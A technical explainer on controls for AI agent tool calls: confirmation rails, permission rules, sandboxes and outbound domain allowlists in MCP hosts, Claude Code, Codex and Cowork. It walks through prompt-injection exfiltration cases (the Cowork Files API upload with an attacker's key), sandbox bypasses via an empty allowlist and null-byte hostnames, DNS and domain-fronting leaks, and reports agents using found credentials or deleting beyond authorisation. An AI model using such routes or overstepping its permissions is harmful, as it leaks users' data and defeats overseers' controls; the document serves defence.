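# Confirmation of destructive actions and network limits for AI agent tool calls

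## How an agent's tool calls are made and where they can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps and acts on other computer systems. The model only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs to fetch a web page, execute a command, delete a record or send money. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one named function with given arguments. Some calls have irreversible effects, and others can send private data outside an organisation, so developers put rules between the request and its effect. Some rules limit network access, for instance by allowing only listed internet domains or by blocking addresses inside a private network. Others hold a destructive action, such as a deletion or a payment, until someone confirms it or proves their identity again. How well a rule works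 depends on where it applies between the request and its effect, and on what made the call bad.

### The path of one call

Suppose a small firm runs an office agent with three tools. `Fetch` reads a web page, `delete` removes a record from the customer database, and `mail` sends a message. An employee notices that a customer appears twice and asks the agent to remove the duplicate, record 4172.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Its main software kits drew close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls. The tool server is the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a server may run on the same machine as the host or remotely, so the firm might run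 its delete tool in its own office and use a mail tool hosted by an outside provider.

Before any call, the host requests a list of tools from each server. An entry gives the tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The model reads this list along with the employee's request. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the deletion then goes like this:

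1. The model emits a tool call: the name of the delete tool and the argument 4172, in a fixed format.
2. The host parses the call, applies whatever rules it has and finds the server that offers the tool.
3. The host sends that server a request with the same name and arguments.
4. The tool server runs the function, and the record disappears from the database.
5. The server returns a result, the host adds it to the conversation, and the model produces either another call or a final answer.

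Only step 4 changes anything outside the conversation, so a check must run before it to protect the record. A check at step 5 can only keep the result from the model. That is more useful with the fetch tool, because the returned page may contain text meant to steer the agent.

The path also loops back to the model. Under the specification, servers report a failed call inside the result so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. A refusal often returns the same way, as text. Blocking one call therefore does not necessarily stop the action, because the model may then make a different call with the same effect.

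### Execution rails

A check on this path is usually called an "execution rail", a term from NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails. In general, an execution rail is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that checks a tool call before it runs or its result afterwards. The term originally had a different meaning. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) used it for custom code that monitored the model's input and output, and the rails supplied with the toolkit checked a chatbot's words through fact-checking, hallucination detection and moderation. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* now reserves the term for rails that control tool calls, their arguments and their results.

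NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* documents two such checks, both plain code that needs no additional model. Tool-call validation runs between steps 1 and 2. It blocks any call to a tool the developer has not declared, and any arguments that do not fit the tool's schema. Tool-result validation runs before the model reads a result. Each result must point to an earlier call, name the same tool and have a well-formed body, and no call may have two results.

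These checks test only form. They catch, with little computation, a call to a tool the model has invented or a call with a missing argument. If the model confuses two numbers and requests the deletion of record 4127, the call passes because it names a declared tool and supplies a valid number. A fetched page with planted instructions also passes because it is well-formed text, and NVIDIA notes that the result check applies no content-safety test. Because the application resends the whole conversation each time, the rail can confirm only that calls and results agree with one another, not where a result came from. NVIDIA still labels the engine that runs these rails experimental.

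### Allow, deny, ask

NVIDIA's two rails either pass a call or block it. Most systems add a third outcome, which is to suspend the call and ask someone. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has all three. According to Anthropic, the host checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. Organisations can also add their own check, called a hook, that runs before the call, but the deny and ask rules still apply even if the hook returns "allow".

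A model can answer the request for approval in place of a person. Since August 2026, Claude Code on most plans has by default sent tool calls to a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

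The idea of pausing for a human decision is much older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a "prescript" as a rule to follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment. Two of its design principles also apply to tool calls almost unchanged.

The principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also calls for skepticism about any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind that result may have changed. Claude Code's option to stop asking about a kind of shell command remembers such a result by saving a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project.

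The other principle is the fail-safe default, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system denies access unless it has been permitted. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use.

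The same choice arises when a check cannot run at all. A system fails closed if it then refuses the call, and fails open if it lets the call proceed. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open by default. Anthropic warns that a hook with a mistyped file path never runs, and that a hook that crashes or times out does not stop the call. A script that ends with exit code 1, the conventional Unix sign of failure, normally doesn't block the call either; it has to exit with code 2. Users can change a setting so that any such failure blocks the call, and Anthropic suggests testing this by deliberately leaving the script missing and seeing whether the call stops.

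NVIDIA's rails fail closed on a malformed call, but their configuration can fail open. If a developer misspells the name of a rail, the toolkit can switch to its older engine, which runs neither of the two checks, and record the change only as a warning in the log. Here too, a setting makes the toolkit raise an error instead. Testing only how the rails respond to bad calls would not reveal this fault, because it affects whether the rails run at all.

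### Where a rule can sit

The easiest place to write a rule is the prompt, the instructions the model reads. "Never delete a record without asking" takes a minute to add, and the model can apply it in light of the whole conversation, including what the employee seems to want. But nothing enforces it. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the host permits. Text from a fetched page is also part of the model's input and can conflict with the developer's instruction.

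The host process can enforce rules on tool calls. It has the parsed call and the conversation, and it can ask the user a question. Its rules are weaker for tools that accept free text, especially a shell, which runs typed commands. The rules compare text, and differently written commands can start the same program. Anthropic says that a deny rule on a command covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. The fix is to restrict the running program instead of matching the command's text. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's permission rules run inside its own process before any tool does, while a sandbox, enforced by the operating system's kernel, confines shell commands and every program they start. The sandbox does not restrict the built-in tool for reading files, so an administrator who wants to protect a file needs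 both a permission rule and a sandbox. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish what the agent can touch from when it must ask, and say the limits on touching should hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

A gateway is a program on another machine that many agents' calls pass through. A fault in one host doesn't affect it, and one administrator can set the same rule for every agent. The MCP revision of July 2026 made gateways easier to build by putting the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the request, so the gateway can authorise a call without reading the body. The tool's name is enough to block all deletions. To block the deletion of one record and allow another, the gateway also needs the argument, so it must either read the body or rely on the tool server having marked the argument to be copied into a header. The gateway usually has no access to the conversation,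 and it can't stop calls that take another route.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents Aegis, an open-source firewall for tool calls. A component in the host intercepts each call and holds it while a separate service checks it. The service first extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for things such as database attacks, sensitive files and leaks of personal data, and finally applies the organisation's own policies. Based on these checks, the service allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending. A pending call waits up to five minutes for a reviewer, who sees the full arguments, and the agent does nothing in the meantime.

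Yuan and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in their test suite. It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically needs a second or more to respond, so speed is not a reason to avoid checking every call. The perfect score deserves less weight because the attacks came from documented techniques, which a list of patterns is good at catching. The researchers acknowledge that new variants may get through. They also exclude calls that bypass the intercepting component, so mediation is complete only for agents that use it. Aegis allows any call that matches no pattern and breaks no policy, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default.

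Requests can also be stopped at the network by an egress proxy, a program that all outbound traffic must pass through. The proxy can refuse a destination however the request arose, whether from the fetch tool or from a script the agent just wrote. Encryption normally hides the content, so the proxy can check little besides the destination. The firm's database and mail provider are both permitted destinations, so a network rule won't stop the agent from deleting the wrong record or emailing the wrong customer.

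The last place to stop a call is the service that receives it. Only this service can check directly whether record 4172 exists, what depends on it, and whether the credentials cover it. Calls that bypass the host and the gateway still reach the service. MCP requires tool servers to validate inputs and control access. It also lets a server answer a call with a question for the user, a feature called elicitation. The host collects the reply and sends the call again with the reply attached. In the announcement of the July revision, the database company Supabase said it wanted this feature for queries that would delete data. The service cannot determine why a call was made, because an agent acting on a stranger's planted text sends the same request, with the same valid credentials, as an agent doing what the employee asked.

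### Three sources of harm

A bad tool call can happen because the model made a mistake, someone misled the model, or the user gave the wrong instruction.

Anthropic's engineers divide the model's own mistakes into two kinds. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. As examples of overeager behaviour, gu-log (2026), summarising Anthropic's account, describes an agent that uses a credential it happens to find and one that deletes something it judged to be in the way.

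Prompt injection means planting text in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In the firm's case, a passage on a web page could lead the agent to mail out the customer list. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, worries about this more than about accidents, and the measurements are hard to interpret. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with the classifier switched on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Within weeks, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported attacks that worked in three or four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are enough to show that the Trajectory Labs result applies to the scenarios it tested and not to injection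 in general.

Anthropic's list omits the user's own error. Its remaining entry is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic argues that blocking the action is the defence against every source of harm on the list. That is right at the moment of execution, but it leaves open how a check can recognise a bad action. How to do that differs by source of harm.

When the model makes a mistake, the employee has the correct information, so a confirmation that displays the record can catch the error. Pattern scans are nearly useless against such mistakes because record 4127 looks as harmless as record 4172. An injection meant to steal data has to send it somewhere, so limits on domains and mail recipients work against it even if nobody notices the planted text. Those limits do nothing about an injected deletion. A confirmation helps against both injected theft and injected deletion,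 provided it shows the real arguments and not the model's description of them.

A mistake in the user's own instruction is hard to catch. If the employee typed the wrong record number, they will approve a prompt that repeats it, and fresh authentication will confirm only their identity. The prompt has to include a fact the employee did not have, such as that the record has eleven open orders attached, and the receiving service holds that information. Failing that, it helps to be able to restore the record afterwards or to use credentials too narrow to delete it. Both measures work equally well when the model or an attacker is at fault.

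## How outbound domain allowlists are matched and enforced

A domain allowlist names the only internet domains that an agent's tools may contact. It applies regardless of the agent's reason for contacting a domain, which is sometimes its main strength. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside server. When Anthropic retried the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user, but a rule blocking the destination would have stopped every attempt.

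An outbound domain allowlist works only if software correctly compares each requested name with the list and the traffic has no other way out. Claude Code's sandbox has failed in both ways.

### What each filter can see

Suppose the firm's fetch tool requests a page from `docs.parcel.example`, the help site of a parcel carrier. Without a proxy, the request has four steps:

1. **Name lookup.** The program asks a resolver, a server that translates names into numeric addresses, for the address of `docs.parcel.example`.
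2. **Connection.** The program opens a connection to that address, normally on port 443.
3. **TLS handshake.** TLS is the encryption that HTTPS uses. The program's first message usually carries the server's name in readable form, so that a machine with many sites can present the right certificate. The two ends then agree on keys.
4. **HTTP request.** Inside the encryption, the program sends a method (GET to read, POST to submit), a path, some headers and perhaps a body. One header repeats the name of the site.

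The domain name appears in the DNS lookup, the TLS handshake and the HTTP request, but these three names don't have to match. The connection uses only the IP address. A filter that checks only one step can therefore approve a request whose destination is different at another step.

With an egress proxy, the program first connects to the proxy and gives it a hostname and port. The proxy checks the hostname, then looks up the address and opens the connection. The program then carries out the TLS handshake through the proxy.

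| Filter | What it can see | What it can refuse | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS filter | The name in each lookup that reaches its resolver | Lookups of unlisted names | Connections straight to a numeric address; lookups through another resolver |
| IP firewall | Address, port and protocol | Connections to unlisted addresses | Any other site at a permitted address |
| TLS server-name filter | Address, port and the name in the first handshake message | Handshakes that give an unlisted name or no name | A false name in the handshake |
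| Ordinary egress proxy | The hostname and port that the program requests; all of an unencrypted request | Connections to unlisted hosts | Anything inside an encrypted connection to a listed host |
| TLS-decrypting proxy | All of the above, plus the method, path, headers and body | Individual requests, such as uploads | Harmful requests that look like permitted ones |

IP firewalls are poorly suited to enforcing domain allowlists because large hosting networks serve many sites from one address, and a site's addresses change. If a firewall looks up the allowed domains only at startup, its addresses will gradually become outdated. OpenAI publishes an example container for its coding agent, Codex, with an allowlist-based firewall. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls that firewall a starting point and tells anyone who relies on it for isolation to refresh the addresses as the DNS records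 expire.

An ordinary proxy avoids this problem because it does the lookup itself, but it relies on the hostname the program gives it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to use domain fronting, in which a program asks for a permitted host on a shared network and then names a different site inside the encrypted connection. If the network delivers the request to the second site, the proxy does not detect it.

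A TLS-decrypting proxy can compare the two names. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, applies its rules and encrypts the request again for the real server. Its rules can therefore be much finer than a list of domains. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes a proxy that permits POST requests to one path of an API and blocks another path on the same host. Formal sells such proxies, but it is right that a filter that sees only addresses can't tell those two requests apart.

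Decryption also lets the proxy keep secrets from the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code has an experimental setting that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a credential. The proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to hosts the user has approved, so a leaked placeholder is useless. However, programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate, and some reject it. The proxy also handles every password and document in readable form, which makes it a valuable target.

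### How a name lookup can carry data out

Even if the allowlist blocks connections to an attacker's machine, a program inside the agent's environment could send out a secret by including it in a domain name it looks up, without needing a reply. When a resolver doesn't have the address cached, it sends a query to the server responsible for the domain. Whoever runs that server can read the full name in the query, including any text in front of the domain. A name can be up to 253 characters long, which is enough for a typical API key.

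An IP firewall that leaves DNS lookups open allows queries for domains that are not on the allowlist. So does a proxy that looks up a name before checking it against the list. The fix is to check each name before any lookup is sent and to give programs no resolver of their own.

According to Anthropic, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox looks up a hostname only after it passes the allowlist, and UDP, the protocol that carries most lookups, can't leave the sandbox. For containers, Anthropic advises removing network access, so that lookups fail and code can reach other hosts only through a proxy on the host machine. The container connects to that proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine.

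### Rules for matching a name

An exact rule is the simplest. `docs.parcel.example` matches that name and nothing else, not even `parcel.example`. Wildcards are where most mistakes happen.

Suppose the firm wants its agent to reach the carrier's main site and all its subdomains, so an administrator writes a rule that accepts any name ending in `parcel.example`. The rule accepts `parcel.example` and `docs.parcel.example`, as intended. It also accepts `notparcel.example`, a different domain that a stranger could register, because the rule allows the match to start in the middle of a word.

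Dots divide a domain name into labels, with the broadest on the right. Whoever holds `parcel.example` controls its subdomains but not `notparcel.example`, so a correct rule compares whole labels from the right. If the allowlist contains `parcel.example` and a tool call requests `notparcel.example`, the last labels match but `parcel` and `notparcel` don't, and the proxy refuses the request. In code, the rule should accept a name only if it equals `parcel.example` or ends with `.parcel.example`, including the leading dot.

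A wildcard at the end of a domain name is worse than one at the start, because it leaves open the part that determines who owns the domain. A rule such as `example.*` matches `example` under every top-level domain, and different people may own each of those domains. According to Anthropic, such a rule in Claude Code matches requests from the built-in fetch tool but has no effect on sandboxed commands, where a wildcard works only as a leading `*.` or on its own.

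Even a correct wildcard can allow too many domains. If a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, a wildcard over its domain allows every customer's subdomain, including that of an attacker who has just opened an account. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that customers can run inside Claude Code's cloud sessions, tells them to list exact names because a broad wildcard allows more subdomains than the tool needs.

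The notation also differs between products. In Codex, `*.example.com` matches subdomains but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` matches both. An administrator who copies a list from one agent to another should test both the bare domain and a subdomain. In Claude Code's list, an entry without a port allows access to every port on the host.

The software has to put a domain name into a standard form before comparing it with the list. Capitals and a final dot don't change a domain name's meaning, so `Docs.Parcel.Example.` and `docs.parcel.example` are the same name. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex trims spaces from the patterns in its list, converts them to lower case, and removes a final dot, simple port numbers and brackets. The requested name needs the same treatment, and names in other alphabets need converting to the ASCII form that DNS uses. Without this step,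 an allowlist blocks names it should allow, while a deny list lets a forbidden name through in an unusual spelling, which is the same asymmetry that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

An IPv6 entry without brackets may mean an address alone or an address plus a port, because colons both separate the parts of an address and introduce a port. For ambiguous entries on a deny list, Claude Code blocks every possible reading. For those on an allowlist, it never opens more than the user wrote. However, Anthropic says that a deny entry blocks nothing if no reading of it makes sense.

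When an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule takes precedence in Claude Code and in Codex, so an administrator can allow a whole domain and still block one part of it.

A redirect is a reply that sends the program to another address, and many programs follow it automatically. If the fetch tool checks only the first address against the list, a permitted site can send the agent to a forbidden one. The tool should stop at each redirect and check the new address the same way. A proxy needs no extra step when the redirect leads to another host, because the program has to request a new connection, which the proxy checks like any other.

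The last rule is that an empty allowlist should block every domain. Treating it as "no restriction" doesn't fit an allowlist, which permits only what it lists. OpenAI says Codex's proxy blocks every domain when there are no allow entries. A program that needs a "no restriction" option should have a separate, explicit setting for it, such as the lone `*` in Codex.

### What coding agents allow by default

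Codex starts with network access off. On a user's own machine, a command that needs the network has to wait for approval. A user can also turn on network access for all commands, but OpenAI says this setting alone gives those commands unrestricted direct access. The domain list takes effect only if the user also turns on a proxy feature, which is off by default and grants no network access by itself.

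In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the user gives it access. OpenAI removes the environment's stored secrets between the two phases. A user who gives the agent access can start with an empty allowlist or a preset of about 70 domains for downloading software, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The user can also limit requests to GET and two other methods meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but data can still leave in the URL of a GET request.

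Claude Code has a different default on a user's machine, where the whole sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Once it is on, the list of allowed domains starts empty. The first time a command tries to reach a new domain, someone or something has to decide, and who decides depends on the permission mode:

- **Manual mode.** The user decides. An ordinary "yes" opens the host for the rest of the session, and the option to stop asking opens it for later ones too.
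- **Auto mode.** The model has to name the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that one command while it runs.
- **Bypass mode.** In this mode, which skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted hosts without asking.

With the strict setting on, the proxy refuses any host that isn't on the allowlist, in all three modes. Anthropic accepts this setting only from the user, the administrator or the command line, and ignores it in a project's own files. Without it, the proxy in bypass mode blocks only hosts that someone has explicitly denied.

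A new environment for Anthropic's cloud sessions can reach only the domains on a default list, which includes software registries. The user can add to the list or replace it, and Anthropic says changes reach running sessions within about a minute. An organisation can offer its members a shared environment with a standard list, but it can't impose a list on environments that members create.

Cursor, another coding agent, instead gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets them run every terminal command without asking, according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*. Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* explains that users and administrators can limit access to a default list of domains plus their own additions, or to their own list alone. Until they do, a command triggered by a planted instruction runs with no approval prompt and no domain restrictions.

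### Where the filter runs and what it covers

A proxy can restrict a program's traffic only if the program can't bypass it. The usual way to direct a program to a proxy is to set an environment variable, a named value that the program can read when it starts. Many programs use this setting, but some don't read it, and a hostile program can ignore it.

Claude Code sets these variables and also blocks connections that bypass the proxy. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the operating system blocks almost every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the design, describes a Unix socket as the only way to reach it. The operating system applies the same limits to any program a command starts, so a script can't escape them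 by launching another script. Codex also relies on the operating system, and its domain rules apply to scripts and subprocesses.

Plain SSH and most database drivers ignore the proxy variables, so they fail in Claude Code's sandbox even when the allowlist includes their host. The user can exclude such a command from the sandbox, but then it runs with no file or network limits. Anthropic also notes that if the excluded command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

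When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, where the domain allowlist doesn't apply. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user first, unless an existing allow rule covers the command. An allow rule written to avoid repeated prompts for a download tool therefore also lets that tool run without domain limits. One setting disables these retries. A second setting is also worth changing, because by default Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, and so without its network limits, if the sandbox can't start.

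The allowlist's largest gap is that it applies only inside Claude Code's sandbox, which doesn't cover the built-in fetch tool, hooks or MCP servers. The fetch tool follows its own permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Allowing the fetch tool to visit a domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's list, but the sandbox's list doesn't restrict the fetch tool.

The office agent from the previous section gets its fetch, delete and mail tools from MCP servers. If the firm ran it in Claude Code, even a careful list of domains for the sandbox would not affect any of them. To put these tools behind the same boundary, Anthropic advises running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the standalone version of its sandbox. This outer boundary still can't control what a remote tool server does after it receives a call.

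Some traffic in cloud sessions also bypasses the environment's allowlist. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, and calls to remote tools the user has connected go through Anthropic's servers. If a user stores an API key for the session, Anthropic generally allows access to that key's hosts too, even if they are not on the list. In 2025, the firewall for GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which was on by default, also covered only processes the agent started through its shell, not MCP servers or the setup steps that ran before the agent started.

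Anthropic deliberately widened this gap in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork first ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved them outside because they were hard to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine updated, and some had to reach other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to permit. This is reasonable for a tool server that someone has vetted, but it means that a network rule for the agent's code does not necessarily limit what the agent's tools can reach.

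### Two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025, and over the next six months researchers reported two errors in how it applied its domain allowlist. An attacker could exploit either one without breaking the operating system's isolation.

The first flaw involved an empty allowlist. Claude Code builds its sandbox on the open-source package `sandbox-runtime`. Versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy contained no allowed domains, according to *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the copy of the public vulnerability record published by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Sandboxed code could then make requests to the outside. This put users who had chosen the strictest setting at risk, and they would have been safer if they had allowed a single domain.

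Version 0.0.16 of the package fixed the flaw, and Claude Code received the fix on November 26, 2025. In an advisory reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), Anthropic thanks an outside developer for reporting the flaw. The record lists its severity as 1.8 out of 10, which seems low for a fault that disabled the control without any visible sign. Aonan Guan, the researcher who found the second flaw, objected that the record names only the package, which most Claude Code users have never heard of. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan argues that a team with the vulnerable setting had no way to learn that its sandbox had been off.

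A tester could have found this error by setting an empty list, having the agent request any outside page, and checking whether the request failed. The agent has to make the request itself because commands that a user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

The second flaw was in how the filter compared hostnames. A program could give the sandbox proxy a hostname containing a null byte, which many low-level functions treat as the end of a string. The filter checked the whole string and approved it because it ended in a permitted domain, but the operating system read only as far as the null byte and connected to the host named before it.

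Respecting label boundaries would not have stopped the attack, because the end of the string was a valid subdomain of a permitted domain. The attack relied on a wildcard rule, since an exact rule compares the whole string and would not have matched.

Accounts differ on which version fixed the flaw. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* reports that Guan found versions 2.0.24 through 2.1.89 to be affected. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the problem and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on March 31, 2026, three days before Guan's report arrived. Under both accounts, version 2.1.90 and later have the fix. Anthropic did not assign the flaw a CVE number or mention it in the release notes, so an organisation that tracks vulnerabilities by CVE number would have missed it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published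 its own notice in May, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026).

Filtering out null bytes fixes only this case. The general fix is for the proxy to read the hostname once, when it arrives. It should reject any character that a hostname can't contain, convert the name to its standard form, and use the result for both the comparison and the connection. If the proxy instead passes the original text to other software after checking it, any difference in how the two programs interpret the name can let a blocked request through. For the same reason, the proxy should not look up the numeric address again after checking it.

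Anthropic's engineers observe that the hypervisor and kernel-level isolation in their products have held up, while a proxy they wrote themselves has failed. They were writing about a different incident, in Cowork, but these two flaws fit the pattern. Years of attacks have hardened operating-system isolation, but the code that interprets a domain list is usually new. It therefore makes sense to add a second filter outside the agent's machine, such as a company firewall or proxy with its own copy of the list. That filter would have refused the unlisted host in both cases, provided it read the name correctly.

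## How data can leave through an allowed domain

Both flaws in Claude Code's sandbox let a program reach a host that was not on the allowlist. Data can also leave when the filter works correctly. In one case, Claude Cowork sent a user's confidential file to a domain on its allowlist, and the file ended up in a stranger's account.

### Why a domain is a poor unit of trust

Suppose a firm keeps its documents with an online storage company and adds that company's domain, `store.example`, to the agent's allowlist. The administrator intends to allow access to the firm's own folders, but all the storage company's customers use the same domain. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The key is encrypted in transit, so an ordinary egress proxy can read only the domain. If a planted instruction includes a stranger's key, the agent can upload the firm's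 files to the stranger's account, and the proxy will let the upload through because the domain is allowed.

An attacker doesn't always need a second account, because some services publish what they receive. An agent that uses the firm's own credential can still expose a file by putting it somewhere public. Other services host pages that anyone can write. PromptArmor, a security company, warns in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that an attacker can use content on GitHub to give further instructions to an agent that has already followed a planted one.

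An allowed service may also fetch other addresses on request, for instance to import a file from a link. The service's own machines make that request, so it never passes through the agent's proxy. Because the address can contain data, one allowed domain with this function can let an agent send data to any other domain.

Limiting the agent to reading closes only some of these routes. An administrator might allow `docs.google.com` so the agent can read the firm's documents, but the same domain hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor points out that a link to a form can contain the answers in its URL, so an ordinary GET request can deliver data to whoever owns the form.

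### The Files API and Claude Cowork

Anthropic's Files API lets programs upload files to an Anthropic account so that Claude can work with them. The API uses the same domain as the models, `api.anthropic.com`, and Cowork can't function without calling that domain.

The researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem on October 25, 2025, before Cowork existed. Claude's chat product could already run code, and its default network setting was called "Package managers only". According to Rehberger's write-up, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, that setting also allowed access to Anthropic's API. Rehberger showed that a document with planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's earlier conversation to someone else's account. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it was a model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope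 and that it should not have closed this one.

Anthropic had still not fixed the flaw when it released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same weakness there:

1. A user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploaded a document that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key.
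3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the files with the help of that document.
4. Claude followed the hidden instructions and sent a loan estimate to the Files API, using the attacker's key.
5. The egress proxy found `api.anthropic.com` on the allowlist and let the request through.
6. The file appeared in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

The file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload.

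This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, to send out customer records in the same way. Neither PromptArmor nor Rehberger gives a success rate. Rehberger says the attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the planted instructions for some time before a reworked version succeeded.

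Anthropic had advised Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program, and PromptArmor agreed. Even an expert would have had little chance of catching this attack, because a single command sent the file.

Anthropic said in its May 2026 account of the case that the sandbox worked as designed. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the domain offers. When Anthropic allowed its API's domain, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

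### How Anthropic repaired it

Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. Each virtual machine gets its own temporary token tied to the user's session, and the proxy forwards only requests that carry that token. It therefore rejects a request with an attacker's key, even though the key is valid and the domain is allowed. The proxy also closes the second route by blocking headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch another address.

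The fix closely follows Embrace The Red's October 2025 proposal to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. It works even if nobody recognises a planted instruction, because no rewording of the hidden text can make the attacker's key match the session's token.

Anthropic runs the API, but it didn't put the check on its own servers because, it says, the origin of a request can be determined only in the virtual machine. At the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program, and the attacker's key belongs to a real account.

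However, a proxy inside the virtual machine may stop working if the agent gains full control of the machine. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's main isolation mechanisms would keep working in that case, because something outside the machine enforces them.

The session token test also works only because a user's Anthropic account is private. On a code host, the same rule would still let an agent publish the user's files under the user's name. An administrator therefore has to consider what each service does with the data it receives.

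### Narrower rules for common services

The table sorts five kinds of service by what an outsider could obtain if an agent followed a planted instruction.

| Service | What an outsider could receive | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | Files that the agent pushes to a public repository or posts as a public snippet | Allow cloning and block pushing, or allow only the repositories that the task needs |
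| Package registry | Data that the agent publishes inside a package | Allow downloads only, or use a read-only mirror |
| Cloud storage | Files uploaded to a stranger's storage area; data in the address of any request to it | Allow only the organisation's own storage area, by exact hostname and path, with its own credential |
| Online documents | Answers submitted to a stranger's form | Allow the paths of the documents needed and block forms |
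| Model provider's API | Files and text sent to a stranger's account | Accept only the session's own credential |

All of these rules except an exact hostname or a mirror need a TLS-decrypting proxy.

**Code hosts.** Cloning a repository uses both GET and POST requests, so blocking all POST requests to a code host would break cloning. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes a more precise rule in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. For `github.com`, the proxy permits GET requests to the path that lists a repository's contents and POST requests to `git-upload-pack`. Clients download through that path, which is so named because the server uploads the data. Pushing uses a different path, `git-receive-pack`, which the policy leaves out.

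This rule holds even when the agent has a credential that would let it write. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the user gives Claude Code a GitHub token and asks it to push a script. The push fails because the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub.

OpenShell also checks which program opened the connection, so one host can have different rules for different programs. For example, only `git` can use the cloning rule. In a preview version of the policy from March 2026, Python and its package installers can connect to GitHub, GitHub's API and PyPI, the main Python package registry, without the proxy decrypting their traffic. The proxy can't apply a read-only rule to traffic it doesn't decrypt, so the limits on `git` don't cover a Python script. An administrator should check every rule that mentions a host, because the loosest one determines what data can leave.

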